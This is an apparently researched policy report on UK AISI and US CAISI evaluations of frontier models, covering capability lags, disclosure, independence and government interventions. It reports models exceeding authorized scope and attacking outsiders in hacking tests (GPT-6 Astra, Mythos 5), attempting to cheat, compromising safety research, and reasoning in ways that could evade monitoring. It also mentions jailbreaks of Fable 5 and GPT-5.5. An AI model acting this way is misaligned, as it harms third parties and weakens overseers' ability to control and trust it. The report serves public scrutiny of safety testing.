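Here θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. When they are equal, the chance of success is 50%. A computer finds the values of θ and δ that best explain which models solved which tasks. The curve has the same shape as the one behind UK AISI's time horizons, but this method doesn't require timing human experts, because a task counts as difficult if only the strongest models solve it.

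CAISI rates models' ability in points similar to chess ratings, on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by 10. V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The 460-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 means GPT-5.5's odds of success are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

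CAISI plots each model's score against its release date. It draws one line through the American models that beat every earlier American model, and another through the Chinese models that beat every earlier Chinese model. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, or how long ago the American line was at the level Chinese models have just reached.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a Chinese model comes out in May 2030 and solves 75% of a set of tasks with a difficulty of 700 points. Its odds of success are 3 to 1, so its score is 700 + 400 × log₁₀ 3, or about 891. Suppose also that the American line stood at 700 in January 2029 and rose by 24 points a month. It would have reached 891 after 191 / 24, or about eight months, in September 2029. The Chinese model's lag is the time from then until its release in May 2030, which is eight months.

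Random error in the scores seems to have little effect on the actual estimate for V4 Pro. CAISI found that the model performed similarly to GPT-5, which was eight months old. If GPT-5 would also score about 800, the American frontier rose by some 460 points in those eight months, or about 57 a month. V4 Pro's score has a margin of error of 28 points, which equals about two weeks of progress at that pace.

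The choice of tests matters much more. The formula represents a model's ability as a single number, but V4 Pro was much further behind in some subjects than in others.

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
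| SWE-Bench Verified | Software repair | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| SMT 2025 | School competition maths | 99% | 94% | 96% |

CAISI weights its five subjects equally. Giving more weight to science and maths would have put V4 Pro closer to the frontier, while giving more to hacking would have put it further behind.

### Can outsiders trust tests they can't see?

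In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro performs about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. CAISI's estimate of a longer lag relies partly on tests that outsiders can't run, so a sceptic might suspect that the American agency picked tests on which a Chinese model does badly.

CAISI responds that it committed to its benchmarks before it saw any results. Private tests also have an advantage because developers can't train a model on them, even by accident. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a science benchmark to check that it was running the model correctly.

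The three tests with the widest gaps differ in how easily outsiders can check them. CAISI built PortBench itself, keeps it private, and had promised but not yet published a full description, so outsiders have to take CAISI's word completely for that result. The other two tests show gaps in the same direction and come from outside CAISI. ARC-AGI-2 belongs to an independent organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation. The hacking challenges come from a public platform run by Arizona State University, though CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on them from only part of the set.

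Developers and CAISI can disagree without bad faith. In its 2025 evaluation, CAISI also found that developers' software engineering scores were optimistic. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* then listed ordinary causes such as different tools, token limits and chance. CAISI acknowledges that its own scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers'. This affects American models as well as Chinese ones, so it should matter less when comparing the two.

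### Which country's models are cheaper?

How Chinese models compare has depended on which American model was chosen. In 2025, CAISI reported that one American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini, cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 to reach a similar level of performance across 13 benchmarks. This single comparison can't establish that DeepSeek's models cost more than American models in general, though NIST presented it as showing that they cost more than "comparable U.S. models".

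CAISI compared the cost of V4 Pro with that of only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, after excluding those that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

Only one model remained after the filter, which is a narrow basis for a conclusion, but the filter doesn't seem to have favored DeepSeek. It removed the expensive American models, which V4 Pro would have undercut by the most. CAISI was asking whether a buyer could get this level of ability for less from an American company, so the closest rival is the right comparison. The result could change whenever either company changes its prices. It also covers only tasks that both models solved, so it leaves out money spent on failures.

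UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compared V4 Pro's cost with that of a much more expensive American model, Claude Opus 4.5. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices and V4 Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. The two institutes' results don't conflict, because Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini are priced for different buyers.

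Low prices also affect how to interpret capability tests. Both institutes give competing models the same token budget, but an attacker is more likely to have a fixed amount of money. A 100-million-token attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, the attacker could make about 70 with V4 Pro, though this would help only if V4 Pro sometimes succeeded.

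### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested the model's hacking ability. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July. People could already use the model through Moonshot's service, but nobody outside the company could alter it yet.

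The main test was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and tries to turn the flaw into the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running code of its choice, which would let an attacker take control.

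Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, and the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, while the American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

On The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so a model anyone would soon be able to download could take over a small, weakly defended network. Because Kimi K3 made only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is wide, from less than 1% to about 45%. The strongest American models had succeeded six or seven times out of ten.

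The size of the gap again depends on which American models Kimi K3 is compared with. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, finished two weeks earlier, gives ExploitBench scores of 57% for Claude Mythos Preview, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for Claude Opus 4.8. Kimi K3 looks only slightly weaker than Opus 4.8, though the comparison is approximate because GLM-5.2's score differs by three points between the two reports. Kimi K3 also roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones. UK AISI reported in April that Opus 4.6, then about two months old, averaged 16 steps.

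The institutes tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off. This is the right way to compare capability, but ordinary customers can't use the models in that state. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. For a criminal choosing a model, the practical difference between Kimi K3 and the American models is therefore smaller than the difference in scores.

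The institutes called the assessment preliminary. Kimi K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability relies on ExploitBench alone. They did not express the gap in months. On broader tests, other organisations placed Kimi K3 closer to the leading models. Chen (2026) reports in *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* that Vals AI ranked it second overall and that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, found its performance comparable to that of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

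### Why estimates of the lag differ

UK AISI's July study found that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models in hacking. The institute had earlier measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in unpublished tests of models released between January and September 2025. For the new study, it ran GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on its cyber ranges and on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each task. For each model, it found the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between their releases.

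*How far behind is open-source AI?*, a personal web page by yaroslavvb, does the same with Artificial Analysis's general index of ability and gets much shorter lags.

| Open-weight model | Tests | Closest American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five subjects | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
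| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Artificial Analysis index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, four subjects | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking only | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |

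The estimates for a single model vary more between tests than the estimates for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 differ on the same test. Both models did worse on The Last Ones, a range that tests a long attack, than on short tasks. UK AISI couldn't tell whether they lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or were bad at following a long plan. It also treats the range result as weaker evidence, because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. V4 Pro's result on The Last Ones falls outside the study's headline estimate of 4 to 7 months, which fits GLM-5.2 better.

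The two institutes tested GLM-5.2's hacking ability on different tasks and both matched it with Opus 4.6, which makes the result more credible. CAISI's estimate of the overall lag fell from eight months for V4 Pro to about six for GLM-5.2, but this change is harder to interpret because CAISI had by then dropped abstract reasoning from its tests, where V4 Pro was far behind.

UK AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it did no special work to get the best performance out of them.

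A shorter lag also doesn't necessarily mean a smaller difference in ability. In the invented example, a Chinese model 191 points behind the American frontier would be eight months behind if the frontier rose by 24 points a month, but only four months behind if it rose twice as fast. American models have improved unusually quickly since late 2024, which may explain part of the fall in the lag from 6–10 months to 4–7. The blogger thezvi made a similar point in *On Kimi K3*. He guessed that Kimi K3 was about six months behind and wrote that the lag was shorter than before, "but the months are denser now".

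The lag in months is still the more useful measure for network defenders. UK AISI treats it as the time they have to prepare. But the institute's estimate is based on open-weight models that had matched American frontier models from no later than February 2026, so it doesn't predict how long such models would take to match the much larger jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

### Newer Chinese models

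The July results may already be out of date. Moonshot released its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October 2026, and it beat GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). The weights were available to download by 4 November from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

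Moonshot says it removed cybersecurity material from the open-weight version's training because open models shouldn't add to people's ability to attack others. kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro* reported that this reduced the score only from 90.5% to 81.0% on the company's own test of building attacks on recently discovered software flaws. Kimi K3 had scored 33.3% on the same test, and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 85.7%.

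If those figures are accurate, Chinese models became far better at hacking within about three months of the joint assessment. But the figures come from a developer with a product to sell, and neither CAISI nor UK AISI appears to have published an evaluation of either newer model.

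## How much do the institutes disclose?

The institutes have tested far more than they have published. CAISI counted more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and UK AISI had studied over 30 models by the end of 2025. Between them, they appear to have published only two full reports on closed models tested before release, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, both in 2024. Raconteur, a business publication, also counted only those two detailed evaluations from UK AISI.

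The rest of the public record is more fragmented. UK AISI's reports now mostly cover a single kind of risk, such as hacking or sabotage, and usually name the models tested. Its trends report covers many kinds of risk but names no models. Its incident report describes a test that went wrong. Some of the institute's other results appear only in developers' system cards.

This may be partly because testing is no longer always tied to a release. OpenAI describes UK AISI's work on its biological safeguards as an ongoing collaboration rather than part of any one launch, so there is no obvious date for a report.

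The table compares eight publications. "Yes" under uncertainty means the publication gives margins of error or explains in words how sure the testers are.

| Publication | Model named | Tested before release | Number of tasks or runs | Safeguards tested | Uncertainty | Limits stated | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Both institutes |
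| Full report on o1 (2024) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Both institutes |
| Full report on GLM-5.2 (2026) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | CAISI |
| Post on the growth of hacking ability (May 2026) | Yes | Some models | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | UK AISI |
| Assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability (July 2026) | Yes | No | Yes | In passing | Yes | Yes | Both institutes |
| Trends report (2025) | No | Some models | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | UK AISI |
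| Report on the July incident (2026) | Yes | Not Mythos 5 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | UK AISI |
| UK AISI's results in the GPT-6 Astra card (2026) | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | OpenAI |

All eight publications state their limits, but the larger gaps in disclosure are in what they cover. Only the Sonnet report gives safeguard results for a named model tested before release. UK AISI's later post on GPT-5.5 came close, but its jailbreak result covered only hacking.

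UK AISI published its incident report a week after the alert, with model names, run counts and a technical paper. In the paper, as quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, the institute said it was "uncertain to what extent the model recognised" that its targets were real people. The institute can evidently publish this much detail quickly, at least about its own mistakes.

### American models in CAISI's reports

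CAISI appears to have published no full report on an American closed model since its December 2024 report on o1. The only later evaluations of named models in NIST's list of CAISI news, as of 4 June 2026, are of DeepSeek models. CAISI has also evaluated the Chinese models Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-5.2 and, with UK AISI, Kimi K3. A non-exhaustive web search on 5 December 2026 also found no later full report on an American closed model.

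CAISI's reports on Chinese models can be very detailed. The one on GLM-5.2 is 21 pages long and includes the 2025 revenue of the model's developer, Z.ai ($105 million). It also compares Z.ai's claims with CAISI's own results. Z.ai had placed the model roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found its overall ability similar to that of the older GPT-5.2.

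A buyer can therefore check a Chinese company's sales claims against a government test, but for American closed models, the public often has only the company's account of what CAISI did. A 2026 Anthropic system card, probably the one for Claude Opus 4.6, has a section on red-teaming with CAISI for "ASL-4", a level in Anthropic's safety policy that requires stronger protections. The section is less than a page long, because the card's table of contents shows that it and the next section both start on page 178.

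CAISI's reports on Chinese models include closed American models for comparison. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, gives scores for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5's system card had come out only eight days earlier, so CAISI can publish at least some scores for an American model soon after its release.

CAISI has good reasons to write more about Chinese models, since it needs no permission to test open-weight ones and has orders to publish the results. But if it found equally serious faults in a Chinese model and an American one, it would probably describe the Chinese model's faults itself, while the public might hear of the American model's faults only if the company mentioned them.

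### What companies say about government tests

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra has two passages on UK AISI's tests. One covers the simulated hacking challenges, in which Astra attacked outsiders in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

The card put the rate of this behaviour at 12%, less than half the 29.2% that UK AISI reported in its own post 25 days later. Because the card includes the number of runs, readers can calculate a 95% confidence interval for its figure, which is about 9.5% to 15%, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. The two figures probably come from different versions of the test or different definitions of an attack.

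In its website summary of the post, AISI says Astra carries out such attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. The passage in the card does not compare Astra with earlier models. In the card's opening overview, OpenAI calls Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and "stronger at respecting safety and security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope". The overview leaves out UK AISI's finding. The statement that Astra "still often proceeds to violate the intended scope of the cybersecurity evaluation" does not appear until section 8.8.

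OpenAI did publish that unflattering sentence. It presents the list as "UK AISI's key findings" but doesn't say in that passage who wrote it. The institute probably had some influence on the wording, because the other passage includes the disclaimer that it "makes no claims about the overall monitorability of the model". We can't tell whether OpenAI left out the comparison with Sol or the institute hadn't finished it before the release.

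The second passage concerns how easily people could monitor Astra by reading its reasoning. UK AISI gave the model competition maths problems to solve without writing any reasoning down. Astra's time horizon on these was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol, though the institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. When the institute told the models what their written reasoning should look like, Astra followed the instructions in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%. Both abilities could help a model evade monitoring, but the institute didn't test whether Astra does so.

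OpenAI's overview acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. No title or summary in AISI's list of posts, which runs to 26 October 2026, mentions these monitoring results, so they may be public only in OpenAI's card.

The card gives more detail about some of the testing by private organisations than about UK AISI's. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read its reasoning for two of those days. The passages on UK AISI mention only "a limited amount of testing time" and don't specify which version it tested.

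The institute's results for Anthropic's models are scattered too. The finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research comes from Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and UK AISI's list has no post about it. The institute did publish a result for Claude Opus 5.5, but in its October follow-up to the July incident. No title or summary on the list mentions the model, so someone looking for government tests of Opus 5.5 could easily miss the result.

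Simula found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, because some depend on Anthropic's internal software and methods. Even a full description of the methods wouldn't have been enough at the time, because Anthropic had shut down both models worldwide to comply with the American export restrictions.

### Two systems without names

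UK AISI found that one system took about 40 times as long to jailbreak as another, but it doesn't name either system or its developer, so readers may be unable to tell why. It calls the better-defended system "Model B". If one company made both systems, its defences probably improved a great deal in six months, but if they came from different companies, the newer system's developer may simply have been more careful. The latter is plausible because the same report compares two recent models from different companies that also took very different amounts of time to jailbreak.

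Readers also can't tell whether customers ever used the version that held out for seven hours. AISI explains in an appendix that it sometimes tests models with "different safeguards to those implemented on the publicly available version". A company choosing a chatbot therefore can't find out whether it is buying the 10-minute system or the seven-hour one, or whether either result applies to the product on sale.

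AISI doesn't name any models or companies in the report's results, because it wants to show trends, not rank developers. This has some merit, since the institute didn't run every test on every model, and newspapers would surely have turned a few uneven results into a ranking. But the 40-fold figure compares two systems, and readers can't tell which ones.

Results published this way are also easy to misreport. Raconteur wrote that UK AISI had evaluated 22 anonymised models and identified more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, which a reader would have taken for a result of the institute's ordinary testing. Adam Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, attributes that figure to a red-teaming exercise with Gray Swan. His account is more reliable because he is the institute's director.

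### Reasons for withholding results

AISI says it withholds the details of its high-risk tests to prevent misuse. A jailbreak works for anyone who copies it, and a set of questions about growing a virus could show a beginner which steps are difficult. Similarly, OpenAI's public account of Astra's safeguards summarizes an internal report and omits information that might help attackers.

This is a strong reason to keep methods secret, but much of the missing information is not about methods. The missing numbers from UK AISI's virus-protocol study, such as how many people took part, would not help anyone grow a virus. It would be just as harmless to disclose whether one company made both systems in the 40-fold comparison, how many experts attacked them and how much inside access those experts had.

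Disclosing names is harder to justify, because naming a system that an expert can jailbreak in 10 minutes might send attackers to it. But attackers can find such a weakness by trying, and this one was already public. A business deciding whether to buy the system probably has no red team and depends much more than attackers do on someone else's results.

Security researchers often report a flaw to the software's maker, allow time for a repair and then publish. In a September 2025 post, UK AISI and the NCSC explored how far such methods could work for AI safeguards, according to AISI's summary. Delaying publication is less useful for an open-weight model, since downloaded copies can't be repaired.

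The institutes have another reason to limit what they publish, which is that they may see developers' confidential information, such as unreleased safeguards, internal policies and a model's hidden reasoning. Companies might share less if they feared it would be published. But the institutes can report test results without revealing any of this. UK AISI has named GPT-5.5 and Astra when reporting unflattering findings. Microsoft began a new collaboration with the institute in May 2026, just after the GPT-5.5 post, so the post apparently didn't deter it. But Microsoft is only one company, and others may have objected in private.

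Keeping test questions private serves a different purpose, which is to make it unlikely that a model has seen them in training. OpenAI suspects that exposure to old, published flaws inflated Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome's V8 engine. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used it to take control. OpenAI also built a second set of tasks from flaws disclosed after Astra's training cutoff.

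Replacing tasks in this way would let the institutes disclose more. They could keep their current questions private and publish the old ones once replacements were ready. In the meantime, they could release the number of tasks, the scoring rules and a few examples. However, new tasks take skilled people a long time to write, and publishing the old ones makes it harder to compare future models with past ones. Publishing dangerous biology questions may never be safe.

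UK AISI already shares many of its tools. It released its testing software, Inspect, in April 2024 and dozens of tests that November, and it has since added a benchmark for breaking out of sandboxes. These tools help others run their own tests, but they don't let anyone check a score that depends on private tasks or an unnamed model. Beaumont calls the institute's evaluations "rigorous, reproducible", which may be true for its own staff and for developers, but outsiders often can't reproduce them.

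An outside auditor could check some of what the public can't see. OpenAI keeps its detailed scenarios for biological attacks private but has shown them to selected third parties for feedback. An institute could give an auditor its private tasks and run records, and publish the auditor's conclusions. METR's review of the July incident is a similar arrangement. Readers would still have to trust the auditor, but they would no longer rely entirely on the institute's word.

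Even a plain list of completed tests would help, because when an institute says nothing about a model, it is hard to tell whether it didn't test the model or found something and kept it private. The news that UK AISI had not tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before release came from people who spoke to the Financial Times, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). A list could give each model's version, the test dates and the subjects covered. If the institute added each entry only after the model's release, the list would reveal no jailbreaks, test questions or product plans.

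## How independent are the institutes?

Neither institute can force a developer to hand over a model. In 2026 the White House asked American companies to keep new models from UK AISI, and its officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. UK AISI has still published several results that embarrassed companies it depends on, so it has some independence in practice, though no law protects that independence.

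### Who chooses the models

Developers choose whether to give the institutes early access to their models. By June 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft were giving the US government early access to their latest models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*. Meta was the only holdout, and the government was reportedly urging it to take part. Under a voluntary arrangement, institutes learn the least about companies that don't take part, and those companies aren't necessarily the safest.

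UK AISI also needs the US government's goodwill. In August 2026, Narayan said that Britain was the only country outside the US with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. The next month, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from the institute. A senior American official said the government wanted to review new models and secure US systems before partners saw the models, Mint reported. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Henry de Zoete, by then UK AISI's director, made a much weaker claim than Narayan's when he told MPs that the institute still had early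 access to some of the world's most capable models.

When access resumed in October, the models being tested included Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan was confident the institute could test the latest generation, but said anyone relying on another country's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Testing after the Americans also leaves less time before a model's release. If American officials took 30 days with a model and the company released it on day 35, British testers who had to wait for them to finish would have five days.

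In the US, the June 2026 executive order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models qualify for its voluntary review. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser until March, said the order was meant only for models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not for minor new versions. But four updates that each raised a model's ability by a fifth would together roughly double it (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07), perhaps without any of them counting as a step-change.

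Industry leaders also helped shorten the review. An earlier draft of the order gave the government 90 days to review a model. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks each phoned Trump shortly before he was due to sign it, and he cancelled the ceremony, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026), which relies on reporting by Semafor. Executives had wanted about two weeks, and the final order allows up to 30 days. Musk and Zuckerberg run companies that build frontier models, so they were lobbying over the terms for reviewing their own companies' models. OpenAI, however, supported the original order.

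### How much the testers see

A company that agrees to a test still controls much of what the testers can examine. OpenAI showed UK AISI unreleased safeguards and internal policy guidance during biology work in 2025. But the institute lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and had limited time with Astra.

The most important gap may be in what testers know about training. Without information about how Anthropic trained Mythos 5, UK AISI's researchers can't check their suspicion that training caused the model's motivated reasoning. Testers may also need to see the rules that a developer trains its model to follow. Otherwise, if a model attacks an outsider, it is hard to tell whether it broke a rule it had learned or had never learned a rule that applied.

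Companies tend to give the deepest access to institutes they work with closely. This creates a conflict of interest, because an agency that relies on a company's models and computers has a reason not to offend it. In mid-2026, Anthropic promised the US government early access to models with new security-sensitive abilities, along with staff and "significant compute" for joint research, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Joint research can still improve a test, since the developer knows its model best.

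### Who decides what the public learns

This dependence doesn't seem to have stopped UK AISI from publishing unfavorable findings. The institute reported that GPT-5.5 had a universal jailbreak, that all five models it checked for cheating attempted it, and that Mythos 5 and Astra attacked outsiders. OpenAI still gave the institute Astra to test before release after it had reported the GPT-5.5 jailbreak.

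Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 is harder to interpret. The White House's request is enough to explain it, but the decision came about a month after UK AISI disclosed what Mythos 5 did in July, so it could look like retaliation. By 23 October, however, the institute had published results for Mythos 5.1 with its cyber filters off, a test that presumably needed Anthropic's help.

UK AISI was also franker about the July incident than its minister. Narayan said the institute had "caught it and stopped it quickly", according to The Indian Express, but the institute reported that some of the behaviour had gone unnoticed for about three days. It would probably have left this out if it published only what suited ministers.

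This evidence is limited because it includes only the unflattering results that were published. UK AISI is part of the government and no statute guarantees its right to publish, so a minister or a developer could have blocked other results without anyone outside knowing.

CAISI has less freedom to publish. Officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told it in June 2026 to halt its public assessments while the government put the executive order into effect, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by the Hindustan Times. The story, which relies on unnamed sources, says White House officials had also told CAISI to take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Most of what the public knows about the terms of those agreements comes from that announcement. A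 White House spokeswoman responded that the whole administration was working closely together and praised Cairncross.

In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* went further, stating too broadly that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. CAISI released draft guidance on uplift studies later that month. Its assessments of GLM-5.2 and, with UK AISI, of Kimi K3 date from July, though both models are Chinese. Members of Congress began asking in August why CAISI's reports on AI systems had stopped.

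CAISI's last known full report on a closed American model came out about a year and a half before the June instruction, so the instruction can't fully explain CAISI's silence about American models.

### Who sets the priorities

CAISI has to both examine American companies and promote their interests. *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) pointed out that CAISI's 2025 mandate includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and ensuring American dominance of international AI standards. Oduro, a policy manager at the research institute Data & Society, objected that CAISI had become "industry's primary point of contact", whereas its predecessor was also supposed to work with academics and civil society. Lutnick used the DeepSeek results to promote American AI, declaring that it "dominates".

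A narrower mandate also has defenders. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, an essay from early in Trump's second term, argued that "AI safety" had come to cover too much, from biased answers to catastrophe, which had made the subject needlessly divisive. It recommended that the government keep the institute, increase its funding and focus it on catastrophic harm by malicious people. CAISI's present focus on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry is close to that. The objection to its role as a promoter of industry still applies, because it could specialise in these areas without also defending the companies it tests.

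The White House has also taken more control of CAISI's leadership. In April 2026, it asked a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started. According to the Hindustan Times, some officials thought the request stemmed from the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor left after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

Around the same time, Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to help manage CAISI. According to CNA, The Information reported on 12 October that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Kratsios. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

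Two former officials told the Associated Press that by 8 November the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. The AP didn't say whether the three officials had formally moved. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, said the administration was treating model safety as a matter of national security, to be decided in secret, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Others thought closer contact with Trump could bring CAISI more prominence and money. Both views could prove right, but more money wouldn't make CAISI's findings more independent. Cairncross's role in managing CAISI is a particular concern because he was reportedly one of the officials who told it to stop publishing, and his office asked companies to withhold models from the British.

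British ministers have a less direct conflict of interest. The government that runs UK AISI also wants AI companies to invest in the country and sees AI as a source of growth. This doesn't seem to have changed any published UK AISI result, but ministers could redirect the institute at any time, as they did when they renamed it in 2025.

### Have tests changed a release?

No finding by either institute appears, from public information, to have stopped or delayed a launch. Findings have led to repairs; for example, OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaws that CAISI reported. The clearest government interventions in a release came from bodies other than the institutes.

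The most drastic step came on 12 June 2026, when the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both are versions of the same underlying model and had already been released. Anthropic could comply only by switching them off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

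Anthropic later confirmed that a discovery by Amazon researchers triggered the restrictions. The researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model then found several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Financial Express had attributed the restrictions to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. That dispute may have made officials less patient with the company, but the Amazon finding is a more specific explanation.

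The US government and UK AISI had both tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Together with private testers and Anthropic's own staff, they spent thousands of hours on the work, and Anthropic says nobody found a universal jailbreak. The Amazon method doesn't contradict this, because it was narrow. But the episode shows that a model can get through government testing and still lose its licence to operate abroad days or weeks later, over a weakness the testers either missed or didn't consider serious.

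Fable 5 returned after about two weeks with a new filter, which Anthropic said blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also rejected harmless programming requests more often than before. The Decoder reported that, during the ban, Anthropic and the government found that several less capable models could spot the same flaws, and that even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit. If so, the ban did little to keep attackers from finding and exploiting the flaws. But most of these details come from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the problem look small.

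Later in June, OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to the government and then, at the administration's request, released it first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI said it accepted this as a "short-term step" but didn't want such a process to become the long-term default, according to Engadget. This is the best example of government access delaying a general release. But officials didn't publish a test result to justify the request, so outsiders can't tell whether a dangerous finding, general caution or the recent trouble over Fable 5 prompted it.

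The White House has also objected to a wider release of a model without stopping it for long. In spring 2026, it opposed Anthropic's plan to give 70 more organisations access to Mythos Preview, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. By 2 June, Anthropic had added 150 organisations, according to CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*.

### Powers to test

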